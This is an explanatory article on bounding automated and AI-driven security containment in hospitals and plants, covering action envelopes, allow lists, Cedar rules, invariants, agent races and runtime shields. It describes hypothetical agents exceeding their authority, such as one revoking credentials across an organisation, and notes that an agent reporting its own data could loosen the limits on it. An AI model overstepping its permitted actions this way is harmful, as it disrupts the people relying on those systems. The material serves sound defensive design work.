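# Can policy limits stop AI security tools from isolating hospital, trading and plant systems?

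## Automated isolation and the limits placed on it

In automated isolation, security software disconnects a computer from the network once it has classified the computer as compromised, without waiting for a person to approve. Isolation is one form of containment. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses that term to mean preventing the expansion of an incident. In practice, containment includes any action that limits an attacker's reach, such as isolating a device, blocking traffic or disabling an account. Isolation is the least selective of these because it cuts off all or most of the device's network access, usually leaving a single link to the security service so that staff can investigate the machine and later release it.

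Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which organisations install on their laptops, workstations and servers, usually carries out the isolation. According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, it continuously collects data on processes, configuration changes and network connections, analyses the data for signs of attack, and can identify and contain a threat, often without human intervention.

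Hospitals, trading firms and industrial plants run some systems whose sudden loss would itself cause damage. In plants, many of these are operational technology (OT), which NIST defines as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. NIST's examples include industrial control systems and building automation. An operator who wants automatic containment without losing these systems writes a policy that allows only specified actions, on specified assets, under specified conditions. How much protection the policy can guarantee depends largely on what happens between the first alert and the disconnection.

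### From signal to executed action

An automated response has four steps. Sensors on computers, mail systems and sign-in services produce signals, such as a report that a program has started in an unusual way. Correlation software combines these signals into a verdict that a particular machine or account is under an attacker's control. A selection step then chooses an action. A final component carries it out by sending a command to the EDR software on the machine or to the directory that holds the accounts.

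Microsoft published a timed example of automated isolation in August 2026. At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. By 09:25:02, Microsoft's software had correlated the alerts, found one affected machine and no sign of movement to others, and selected isolation. The isolation command started at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28, after which the machine could exchange only management traffic with the security service. The whole process took 128 seconds, and nobody at QNET took part. Another component could have refused the isolation during the last 26 seconds, after the software had selected it.

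This is a vendor's account of a favourable case. The timing starts at the first alert, when the attacker's code was already running on the machine. The case is good evidence that the whole sequence can finish in about two minutes, but weaker evidence of what the isolation prevented, because Microsoft observed no attempt to spread before or after it.

### When software chooses the response

The older way to automate a response is the playbook, a written procedure that a program runs when a given alert comes in. For example, a playbook might block an address and open a ticket. Security teams run playbooks on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. People choose the actions long before an incident, and anyone who reads the playbook can tell what it will do, though it may still act on the wrong machine.

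An AI system that chooses among responses moves that decision to the moment of the attack. The designers supply a menu of actions and some constraints, and the software picks from the menu using data about the incident. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper on critical infrastructure, defines agentic defence by whether the software has discretion over the response, largely regardless of the technique it uses. Under this definition, an agentic system selects among several response strategies by assessing context, and takes actions with operational or cross-domain consequences without a human authorising them at the time. Humans approve the architecture and the constraints beforehand. Deterministic playbooks, rule-based isolation and platforms that wait for confirmation fall outside the definition, however fast they run.

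The person writing the limits can review a playbook with one trigger and one action line by line. When a system picks among several actions, against thousands of assets, in situations nobody listed, the reviewer can't check every choice and has to limit the set of actions available to the software. That set is the action envelope, meaning the automated actions that a policy permits depending on the asset, time, data and circumstances. Yazdinejad and colleagues call theirs an Autonomy Envelope. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) takes the same idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which ties a vehicle's autonomy to a bounded operating domain. The software still chooses the action, but if the envelope works, it can choose only from actions that somebody has accepted.

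The conditions in an envelope refer to facts such as an asset's role, whether a maintenance window is open, or whether a patient procedure is in progress. These facts are the policy's context. Detection software also gathers a lot of information, but most of it is about the attack. Whether a server matters at a given moment is a fact about the business, and it is often stored in a different database or known only to particular people.

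Yazdinejad and colleagues describe three levels of automated response. Current systems run on rule-based orchestration and predefined playbooks. Emerging systems adapt their response to context inside constrained settings. Fully agentic systems, which can select responses independently and without real-time human intervention, remain "largely conceptual or early stage". Kang and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that fully unattended defence is "not yet ordinary practice". Neither group counted deployments. Yazdinejad and colleagues use what they call a conceptual policy lens, and Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment, which is old for this field.

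The boundary between bounded and agentic automation is also less clear than the levels suggest. At QNET the software evaluated the incident, selected isolation as the action most likely to contain it, and carried it out without human approval, which nearly meets the definition of agentic. It still counts as bounded automation because the vendor fixes the set of actions, the function covers only workstations, the isolation expires, and an operator can release the machine at any time. Operators can already turn on this kind of automation (Microsoft released this function in preview in May 2026), so limits have to work for it first.

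### Losing a service while every device stays connected

A policy that lists devices software must never isolate does not prevent every outage, because a service can also become unavailable in other ways, such as when software blocks a user's account. In April 2025, organisations that use Microsoft Entra, which handles sign-in for Microsoft 365, found accounts locked. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator's first-hand report, describes one case. At 05:01 UTC on a Saturday, an automatic process invalidated the account's existing sign-in tokens, which forced a fresh sign-in. Entra had meanwhile flagged the account for leaked credentials and blocked the new sign-in. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, stopped working for that user even though the computer was still running and connected.

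As far as anyone has established, no attacker was involved. Microsoft's support staff explained that the company had mistakenly logged some tokens, and that invalidating them generated false alerts. Their statement dates the alerts a day later than the administrator's own log does. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, another administrator describes losing about half a dozen accounts, all with multi-factor sign-in, and a Microsoft spokesperson confirms that the company "inadvertently generated security alerts".

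The administrator got back in by resetting a password. A program that signs in with its own account has no user present to do that, so whatever depends on the program is held up until somebody notices. This is an example of effective isolation, which means the loss of a system's service by any route, including disabled accounts or a blocked dependency, even when every device stays on the network.

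Kang and colleagues describe a larger, hypothetical version. An organisation's clocks drift apart after maintenance, and one-time sign-in codes, which depend on synchronised time, begin to fail. A defence agent with too much authority classifies the burst of failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. Because the agent isolates no devices, an operator who counted only isolated devices would miss the incident. The scenario involves no measurement, but none of its steps is unusual.

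### The case for acting and the case for holding back

Switching the automation off is also risky. An attacker who controls one machine can steal credentials from it, move to the next and start encrypting files. Isolating the machine interrupts this, however the attacker got in. NIST's guide warns that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. It suggests that organisations consider letting their tools carry out some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised endpoint to an isolated repair network or halting an infected container.

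The same entry in the guide recommends that incident handlers be able to select containment actions manually, either instead of or alongside automated ones. myctrl.tools' *IR-4(5) Automatic Disabling Of System*, which reproduces a US federal security control, calls for a configurable capability to disable a system automatically when defined violations occur. It also says organisations should consider whether that capability conflicts with their continuity requirements. The violations include software errors that could endanger people, so shutting a system down is sometimes the safer choice. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams might hesitate over automatic action because it can affect business operations.

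### What "reliably prevent" can mean

Suppose a factory's office network has thirty workstations and one server that schedules production. The policy permits automatic isolation of the workstations but forbids it for the server. Three different kinds of event could show that this policy does not reliably prevent harmful isolation.

The software might isolate the server even though the policy forbids it, perhaps because a second security tool can send the same command without checking the policy. This is a failure of enforcement, because the rule was right but nothing stopped the action. Fixing it means repairing the enforcement point, the component that can block an action before it takes effect, and making sure that every command passes through it.

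An isolation can also do harm when enforcement works. For example, the software isolates a workstation, as the policy permits, and shipping stops because the packers moved label printing there last week. The specification is at fault if nobody wrote a rule for machines like this one. If a rule existed but the record of the workstation's role was out of date, the context is at fault.

Isolating the workstation disrupts the packers' work whether or not the machine was really compromised. Isolating a clean system is the more embarrassing case, and vendors work to make it rare. Microsoft claims that at least 99% of its automated containment actions are aimed at real attacks, a measure called precision. High precision is worth having, but it does not measure disruption to work, because an isolation aimed at a real attack counts as a success even if it stops the shipping.

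Kang and colleagues describe a scenario close to the border between failures of enforcement and failures of context. An agent detects mass file renaming on a critical application server, classifies it as ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was an approved bulk migration, and the isolation takes down a customer-facing service. They score the isolation as outside the declared envelope because the envelope did not encode the migration window. That seems slightly odd, since a component checking the command at that moment would have had no record of the migration and would presumably have let it through. For deciding what to repair, the case belongs with the failures of context. Their own remedy fits that reading, since they say the agent should drop back to advising a human when information about planned changes is missing.

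In the remaining case, the attacker is on the server. The policy, applied as written, blocks a needed isolation, and the attacker moves on to the workstations even though no component has malfunctioned. The operator accepted this risk, knowingly or not, when the server went on the forbidden list.

Commercial products offer these restrictions in the form of exclusions, which are settings that exempt a named device, account or address from automated action. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage automation exclusion policies* gives the example of a playbook that blocks a batch of domains but skips the mission-critical ones. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises customers against using exclusions because they can weaken protection against sophisticated, high-impact attacks. That reasoning is sound, although a vendor has some interest in its product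 acting freely. The automatic response cannot act against an attacker who takes over an exempt account, so the attacker keeps the account until another system or a person intervenes.

These failures need different fixes. Better enforcement makes it less likely that the scheduling server goes offline against the rules, but it doesn't help the workstation with the label printer. Forbidding more actions would have kept the labels printing, but would also have let an attacker stay on more machines until a person stepped in. An operator can reduce both harms by giving the policy more specific rules and more current information, so that it blocks isolation of the label workstation during packing hours and allows it at night. Somebody then has to write each added condition correctly and keep it up to date.

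## How a policy lists the permitted actions

A rule that lets software isolate a workstation at night but not during packing hours combines a machine, a time and an action. Kang and colleagues generalise such rules by turning the operating domain they borrow from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain" (ODD), into a set of permitted combinations with four dimensions:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

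A stands for classes of assets, T for time windows, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive responses. The multiplication signs denote the set of all possible combinations of one item from each. ODD_sec, the permitted set, contains only the combinations that the operator has chosen. An action is permitted if its whole combination is in that set, so the same response on the same machine can be permitted at one hour and not at another.

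### The four dimensions in a company's policy

Kang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a policy for a company's security team. Under "assets", the software may isolate computers outside production and revoke accounts confined to a test environment. Two people must approve actions on customer-facing services and on the roles that administer production systems.

The time windows allow automatic action during supervised normal operation and approved periods with few changes, but not during maintenance, migrations, software deployments or change freezes. The policy also limits automatic action by the sensitivity of the data that the affected session handles. It permits action on sessions with public data, internal data or data at the lowest level under ISMS-P, a Korean certification scheme for information security and privacy. Sessions that touch trade secrets or sensitive personal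 data need explicit authorisation beforehand.

The permitted responses are observing, alerting, throttling (slowing a connection) and isolating a single machine. The policy forbids revoking credentials across the whole organisation or changing security policies across several organisations that share a service.

"Forbidden" has several meanings in this example. For a production role it means that two people must approve the action, and during a migration it means that the software may only advise. The policy is also unclear about whether the software may revoke a single account. The asset entry allows it to revoke a test account, but the permitted responses omit revocation and the forbidden responses include only organisation-wide revocation. Two engineers could therefore implement the policy in good faith and disagree on this point.

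### A list with 180 combinations

Suppose a hospital sorts its equipment into four classes: office workstations, clinical workstations, servers and medical devices. It distinguishes three windows (daytime, night and maintenance) and three data levels (public, internal and patient records). Its security software has five responses: observe, alert, throttle, isolate and revoke an account. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations, and the hospital permits these:

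| Response | Assets | Windows | Data | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, alert | All four classes | All three | All three | 72 |
| Throttle | Office and clinical workstations | Daytime, night | Public, internal | 8 |
| Isolate | Office workstations | Daytime, night | Public, internal | 4 |
| Revoke an account | None | None | None | 0 |

The hospital permits 84 combinations, but 72 of them involve only watching or reporting. The other three responses interfere with somebody's work, and the hospital permits just 12 of their 108 combinations.

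At two in the afternoon, the software requests permission to isolate an office workstation that holds internal documents. This combination of asset, data, response and time window is on the policy's list, so the isolation goes ahead. That evening, the software makes the same request while technicians are updating the workstation. Only the time window has changed, from normal hours to maintenance, but the new combination isn't on the list, so the request is denied.

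The software then asks to isolate a new device that nobody has tagged with an asset class. The request matches none of the 180 combinations, so a policy that permits only listed combinations refuses it. Read strictly, the same policy would also stop the software from raising an alert about the device. The hospital can avoid that by leaving asset conditions out of the rule for observing and alerting.

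The hospital needs to list whole combinations because separate lists for each dimension would also allow the software to isolate a server. Servers would have to appear among the acceptable assets, since the software may observe them, and isolation would have to appear among the acceptable responses. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by noting which responses each restriction affects.

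### Allow lists and exclusion lists

The hospital's policy is an allow list, which permits only what it names, whereas an exclusion list permits everything except what it names. For the 180 known combinations, an exclusion list naming the 96 that the allow list omits would produce identical decisions. The two differ when a request involves something that nobody considered when writing the list.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for allow lists in a 1975 paper on protecting stored information, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces for a computer security course. They reasoned that people will give some objects in a large system too little thought, so denying permission by default is safer. They added that a mistake in an allow list tends to block legitimate access, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in an exclusion list tends to grant improper access, which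 can go unnoticed in normal use.

Their point about neglected objects applies to a newly installed infusion-pump server. An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. O’Brien, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* that the server manages the file of drugs, doses and flow rates that the pumps use, distributes software updates and collects usage data. In their reference design, the pumps also connect to patient records through the server. Isolating the server would cut off updates and the connection to the records, but it would not necessarily stop a pump in the middle of an infusion, because the pump holds its own copy of the drug file.

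Suppose engineers install this server on Monday and the inventory team records it on Thursday. With an exclusion list, the software may isolate the server from Monday to Thursday because nobody has exempted it. If the exclusions name individual devices, as they often do in commercial products, the software may still isolate the server after Thursday, until somebody adds its name. With the hospital's allow list, the software can't isolate the server on any of those days, so an attacker who breaks into it on Tuesday keeps the connection until a person or another tool intervenes.

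An allow list can still include the server by mistake. If an inventory tool labels every new Windows machine an office workstation, the new server will get that label too, and the policy will allow the security tool to isolate it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about noticing mistakes applies less well to isolation. A person wrongly refused access to a file complains, but a policy that wrongly refuses an isolation is refusing a program, which may not attempt that isolation until an attack. The allow list is still the better default for disruptive actions in a hospital, because somebody has to think about a machine before software can disconnect it. But staff have to review the refusals, because otherwise missing permissions can go unnoticed for as long as missing exclusions.

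### The list as code

Operators can write such a list as policy-as-code, meaning rules in a text file that a program evaluates for each request. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is one language for this. The following rules express the hospital's permission to isolate office workstations and add a prohibition for machines that support patient care:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"containment",
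  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource
)
when {
  resource has assetClass &&
  resource.assetClass == "office workstation" &&
  ["daytime", "night"].contains(context.window) &&
  ["public", "internal"].contains(context.data)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource
)
when { resource.supportsCare == true };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the machine it concerns. A computer at the reception desk might be an office workstation that also prints patients' wristbands. The permission and the prohibition both match it, and Cedar refuses the isolation because a matching prohibition overrides any number of matching permissions. Cedar also refuses if no rule matches. The order of the rules makes no difference. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that describes the language, notes that the same request with the same rules and data always gets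 the same decision.

Cedar's guide to writing policies distinguishes explicit refusals, which happen when a prohibition matches the request, from implicit refusals, which happen when no permission does. If an engineer later permits the software to isolate all servers at night, a pump server that was protected only by the lack of a permission loses that protection, while one under an explicit prohibition keeps it.

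Not every system resolves conflicts this way. In Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, the policy writer has to add a line to refuse requests by default. The project's documentation gives this line as `default allow := false`; without it, a request with missing fields can produce an undefined result instead of a refusal. According to NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*, the company's Permission Service, which also uses Cedar rules, decides between permissions and prohibitions by a configured priority. A reviewer of that service therefore needs the configuration as well as the rules.

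Missing information can cancel a prohibition even when the precedence is correct. If the reception computer has an asset class but no `supportsCare` tag, evaluating the prohibition produces an error. According to the Cedar documentation on authorisation, the engine skips any rule that produces an error. The permission still matches, so the software may isolate the computer. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because refusing every request whenever any rule fails would let one faulty rule among 101 shut down a working application.

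Cedar can check rules against a schema, a description of the data they should expect. Cedar's security guide lists the use of an optional tag without first testing that it exists among the mistakes this check catches. Adding the test removes the error, but it does not protect the reception computer. The prohibition now finds no tag, evaluates to false and still does not apply. The hospital has to reverse the condition so that a missing tag counts as a reason to refuse:

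```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has supportsCare &&
  resource.supportsCare == false
};
```

The software may isolate a machine only if somebody has recorded that the machine does not support patient care. This rule creates more work for the inventory team and blocks more isolations.

The Cedar developers have modelled the language in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and they test the working engine against that model. This gives strong assurance that the engine will apply a rule as written. According to the security guide, whoever writes the rule is responsible for its correctness, and a proof about the engine would hold with either version of the prohibition above.

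AWS also sells a product that checks AI agents' requests against Cedar rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two AWS engineers, distinguishes facts that the language model cannot alter, such as a customer tier in a signed sign-in token, from values that the model supplies in its request. A containment policy needs the same distinction. If the agent itself reports that a machine holds only internal data, the limit on the agent depends on the agent's own claim. The asset class and data level should come from a source that the agent cannot write to.

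The same engineers describe software that checks rules for mistakes. In one example, a permission covers refunds under $100 for gold customers, but a prohibition blocks refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the permission never takes effect. A hospital could make this mistake with a broad prohibition on isolation and discover it only during an attack. The software can find such conflicts in advance, but it cannot tell which rule the author meant.

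### Limits on number and duration

The hospital's list has a serious omission because it doesn't limit how many office workstations the tool can isolate. Isolating each workstation uses the same permitted combination, so separate requests to isolate all 300 would pass and the office would stop working.

Cedar alone cannot count requests, because it evaluates each one without reference to earlier ones. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, an AWS extension that adds conditions on the sequence of actions, such as keeping a running total below a limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* distinguishes these conditions from rules about clock time, which Cedar can already express.

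Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* includes such a limit in a document meant for managers. It is a table with one row for each security task an AI agent performs. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for its actions, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and when the permission expires. The five levels of independence run from L0, where a person does all the work, to L4, where the agent acts alone and people audit it afterwards. At L2 a person approves each action, and at L3 the agent acts by itself within set limits.

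Zeltser assigns these levels separately to reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Isolation counts as writing, because the agent can reconnect the machine through the same product. Stopping a program counts as deleting, because the contents of its memory are lost. In Zeltser's sample row for isolation, which uses invented values, an analyst approves every isolation, and the head of incident response must approve any that involves a server or more than five workstations. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent may move to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter are a signal to keep or restore approval for each isolation. The agent also returns to L2 if the row expires without renewal.

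SecODD's four dimensions do not include the number of machines, the confidence of the detection or the expiry date. The matrix has no standard column for time windows or data sensitivity, though an operator could write them into a row's limits. A hospital could use both formats together, with a matrix row to record who accepted a risk and Cedar rules to carry out the decision. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run, and advises lowering any permission that neither the tools nor a manual check can enforce.

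Classifying isolation as a write action needs care in a hospital, because on its own it would put a pump server in the same group as a spare laptop. Reconnecting the pump server restores the network setting, but not the treatment records that staff did not receive while it was isolated. Zeltser allows for this by asking whether people can undo an action faster than its damage spreads.

Many organisations have not written such a list. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and another 39% said they used it informally, with no policy.

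### Exceptions for a severe attack

Kang and colleagues allow exceptions to the list. Their extension predicate, Φ(ω, c), tests whether an exception applies to a combination ω under the observable circumstances c, such as the severity of the incident. In their example, a high-severity sign of ransomware together with a fresh attestation (typically a signed report that a system is running the expected software) may temporarily allow the security software to isolate a production system that the static list protects.

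The definition does not quite produce this result, because it requires ω to belong to ODD_sec already, and isolating a production system does not. Read literally, it lets Φ select only from actions the operator has already permitted. Elsewhere in the paper, an action passes an audit if it satisfies either ODD_sec or Φ, which suggests that Φ is meant to add combinations from outside the set. The paper's formula for apportioning responsibility complicates this reading, because it counts any action outside ODD_sec against the operator and has no term for Φ. An isolation could therefore pass the audit and still count against the operator who allowed it.

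An operator can avoid the ambiguity by listing in advance which combinations an exception may add. The hospital might allow servers to be isolated day or night, at all three data levels, when there is strong evidence of ransomware. These six additions raise the number of combinations that permit isolation from four to ten while the evidence lasts. In Cedar, the hospital would need a conditional permission for servers as well as an `unless` clause in any prohibition that covers them, since lifting a prohibition does not grant permission. NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* shows a similar clause for emergency access, which lifts a general prohibition for a requester with a "break-glass" mark. That exception depends on who makes the request, whereas SecODD's depends on what the software has detected.

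There are good reasons for such exceptions. If ransomware is encrypting a production server, the hospital may lose that server whether or not the software isolates it, and quick isolation could save other servers. A fixed prohibition also protects an attacker on the server, just as an exclusion does. Without a written exception, staff may improvise one during the attack, for example by turning off the whole policy.

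The objection is that the prohibition becomes only as reliable as the evidence used to lift it. Suppose the hospital's servers run 200 large file jobs a year, such as backups and migrations, and two ransomware attacks reach them. If the detector recognises both attacks but mistakes 1% of the routine jobs for ransomware, the exception would permit isolation four times that year, twice for attacks and twice for routine jobs. A vendor's overall precision figure could hide this, because server isolations would be a small share of all isolations.

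Let p be the share of the exception's openings caused by real attacks, B the net benefit of isolating a server during a real attack, and C the harm from isolating a healthy one. The exception is worth having on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. With two attacks and two mistakes, p is one half, so B has to exceed C. If the hospital reduces the detector's mistakes to 0.1% of routine jobs, B only has to exceed a tenth of C. These numbers are invented. A real hospital would struggle to estimate any of them for events this rare, which is a reason to keep exceptions narrow.

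The paper's example of evidence, a fresh attestation, would not prevent the most obvious mistake. In the bulk-migration scenario, it could confirm that the sensor reporting the renamed files is working properly, but it would not show that the renaming is legitimate. For that scenario, Kang and colleagues recommend, besides the fallback to advice, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Both would be sensible conditions for the exception too, provided that the two signs do not come from the same burst of renaming.

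An attacker may also be able to fake the evidence and get the hospital's own software to disconnect a server. If a system is too important to risk this, the hospital can add a separate prohibition with no `unless` clause. In Cedar, exceptions in other rules cannot override that prohibition, as long as the system's tag is present and correct. A person will then have to decide whether to disconnect the system during a real attack.

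## Turning safety conditions into checkable rules

The hospital's rules so far compare recorded values, such as an asset class or a time window. A rule engine can't check "Do not endanger patients" this way because the instruction specifies no machine, quantity or limit, and the harm may come hours after the isolation that caused it. "Keep the process safe" has the same problem in a plant. Somebody has to replace each instruction with a condition on data that the hospital or plant collects, and each replacement loses part of the original meaning.

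### From a sentence to a number

Staff first name a service whose loss would endanger patients. In the emergency department, one such service is access to new X-rays and CT scans, which doctors read on three imaging terminals.

The next step is to map what the service depends on. A terminal needs a network connection, the archive that stores the images, a login server that checks the doctor's password, and a DNS server, which translates the archive's name into a network address. If one terminal goes offline, the other two still work, but none of them can work without the archive.

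A program still cannot read "access to scans" directly, but it can check whether the terminal has signed in with a test account and fetched a test image within the last minute. That test uses the archive, the login server and the DNS server. It is a better variable than whether the security software shows the terminal as online, because an isolated terminal usually keeps its link to the security service and may look online there.

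Clinicians should set the threshold, since it is a judgement about care. If they require all three terminals, the software can never isolate one, even when an attacker controls it. If they require only one, a single hardware fault during an incident could stop the department. Suppose they choose two. The rule then becomes:

working terminals − working terminals the action would cut off ≥ 2

The rule has to predict the result, because a measurement after the isolation would come too late.

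Staff also have to decide how the checker treats unknown values. Suppose the third terminal has reported no test result for ten minutes. If the checker counts it as working, an isolation could leave the department with one working terminal. If the checker counts it as failed, it can still isolate that terminal but not either of the other two. Counting it as failed is usually right for a service like this, but it blocks a needed isolation when only the reporting has stalled. If somebody is on duty, the software can instead advise them, as in the bulk-migration scenario.

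No default can make up for a fact that nobody records. Suppose the hospital has no data on whether a doctor is using a terminal for a patient right now. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on any checker that faces two situations requiring different decisions:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the risk that the checker approves an unsafe action, and β is the chance that it withholds a safe and useful one. δ measures how different the two situations look in the data, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinguishable. If the data doesn't show whether a terminal is in use, δ is 0. A checker that approves 90% of isolations of idle terminals (β = 0.1) must then also approve at least 90% of those that interrupt a doctor. No rule using the same data can do better. If recording keyboard activity raises δ to 0.8, the minimum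 risk falls to 10%.

### Rules about actions, states and totals

The condition on the terminals is an invariant because it must hold after any action. The entries in the hospital's allow list apply to a single action based on its own features, while a cumulative limit depends on what the software has already done.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the checker needs to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
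| Rule about one action | Never isolate the image archive | The asset, time, data and response | A long run of permitted isolations |
| Invariant | At least two imaging terminals must keep working | The current state and the action's effect on it | The loss of a service that nobody described |
| Cumulative limit | At most five isolations per hour | A shared record of earlier actions | Five isolations that include all three terminals |

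An invariant takes account of losses that the software did not cause. If one terminal breaks down, the invariant blocks isolation of the other two, while a cumulative limit would still allow all five isolations. But the cumulative limit requires no knowledge of what the machines do, so it limits the damage even when staff have overlooked a service.

In their clock-drift scenario, Kang and colleagues attribute the mass lockout partly to the lack of a cap on how much the agent could affect. A cap could have stopped the revocation of credentials early even if nobody had anticipated clock drift. It would have to count accounts rather than commands, because a single command may revoke credentials across the whole organisation. It would also have to apply to all tools combined, because two products that each allow five isolations per hour allow ten between them.

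### Two agents and three terminals

Suppose all three imaging terminals are working, and two security agents find suspicious programs at almost the same moment, one on terminal 1 and the other on terminal 2.

1. The first agent counts three working terminals, calculates 3 − 1 = 2, and passes the check.
2. The second agent also counts three, because the first has not acted yet, and passes the check too.
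3. The first agent isolates terminal 1.
4. The second agent isolates terminal 2.

The department now has one terminal, although both agents applied the rule correctly to data that was accurate when they read it. Programmers call this a race. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating AI agents that share data, defines one form of race in which two agents read the same version of a record and both commit changes, the second without rereading the record after the first commit.

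In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) reproduced such races in a database. They scripted sixteen operations, including disabling an account, and had another program change the data just before each write. When the software read the data, checked it and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the decisions produced an unsafe write. That figure depends on the forced timing and the mix of scripted changes, so it does not estimate how often races happen in practice. When the database tested the safety condition in the same statement that made the change, none of the 3,520 decisions produced an unsafe write under the researchers' declared conditions.

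The terminals need a further step, because each agent changes a different terminal's record. Zheng and colleagues point out that a conditional write can test the row it modifies, whereas conditions on other rows require coordination. The hospital can provide this by keeping the count in one record that both agents have to change:

```
UPDATE imaging_service
SET available = available - 1
WHERE available >= 3;
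```

The first agent's request lowers the count from 3 to 2. The database makes the second request wait, then finds a count of 2 and changes nothing. The second agent must treat this as a refusal. The check is now atomic, meaning no other change can come between the test and the update. An agent may send the isolation command only after its update succeeds, so the update works as a reservation.

Another solution is a serializable transaction, in which the database detects the conflict and makes one agent start again. This took a median of 0.68 milliseconds in the tests, compared with 0.19 milliseconds for putting the condition inside the write. Both delays are trivial next to the two minutes between alert and isolation at QNET.

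The three lines above leave out some bookkeeping that a working reservation needs. Each reservation has to record which terminal it is for, or two requests for the same machine will use up two places. The system should return the place if the isolation command fails, but not merely because time has passed, since the terminal may still be cut off. The count also has to drop when a terminal breaks down by itself.

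The agent should not supply the values used in the check, just as it should not supply the asset class or data level. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that compared version numbers to block a write if the record had changed since the agent read it. When the language model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions still led to an unsafe write, because some models often gave a different number from the one they had been shown. There were no unsafe writes when the system used its own record of the number.

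That stricter guard also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, such as a new audit entry, while the guard that tested the actual safety condition blocked none of them. Records change constantly during an attack, so a guard that blocks actions after every change would prevent many necessary isolations.

The reservation still fails if a third agent isolates the DNS server. All three terminals stay connected, so the count does not change, but no doctor can open a scan. Isolating the login server or disabling the account that fetches images could do the same. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside their declared conditions, and the guard stopped none of them.

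To catch this, the checker has to trace each action through the dependency map. It removes the component the action affects and counts the terminals that still have everything they need. If there is only one DNS server, isolating it leaves no terminals working, so the checker blocks the action. If there are two, isolating either one leaves all three terminals working, but two agents can each isolate one in the same kind of race and leave none working. The reservation therefore has to cover every shared component whose loss could break the service.

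An approval can also go out of date before the command runs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews AI control of telecommunications networks, where separate controllers make decisions that are acceptable individually but conflict through shared resources. It proposes attaching to each approved decision the assumptions it relies on, and checking the decision again when an assumption changes. Permission to isolate terminal 1 would then lapse if terminal 3 failed first. This is a research proposal with an initial design, and the paper lists experimental evaluation among the open problems.

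### A simple checker with authority over a complex controller

Engineers of aircraft and other physical systems have long used controllers they cannot fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system while it stays within a safe range. As the system nears the edge of that range, a decision module hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

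Recent work still builds on Simplex. *GURU* (2026), which presents a design for AI agents in engineering and operations, describes how Simplex has been used in flight control and spacecraft and extends it to several layers of agents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex because realistic learning-based systems cannot yet be completely verified.

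*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes runtime assurance, which switches to a trusted backup when the system leaves its operating range, from a shield, which rejects or replaces a single unsafe command. The check on the imaging terminals is a very small shield that looks one step ahead.

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) build shields for network defence that also account for later moves. In their model, an attacker and a defender take turns, and each machine is clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. The calculation starts with the set of states that break the safety rule and works backwards. It adds any state where it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads into the set, and any state where it is the defender's turn and every move does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. From any remaining state, the defender can keep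 to the rule indefinitely, and the shield permits only actions that lead to other remaining states.

For the terminals, the shield can give a different answer from the simple count. Suppose an attacker controls terminal 1 and can disable one terminal, once. The count allows terminal 1 to be isolated because two would remain. If the attacker also has a foothold elsewhere, they can then disable terminal 2 and leave only one, so the shield blocks the isolation. If terminal 1 is the only foothold, isolating it ends the attack, so the shield allows it. The right answer therefore depends on whether the attacker has another foothold, which defenders rarely know during an incident.

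Some shields work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action in a small simulated world and blocks any whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents still broke the safety rule a small number of times.

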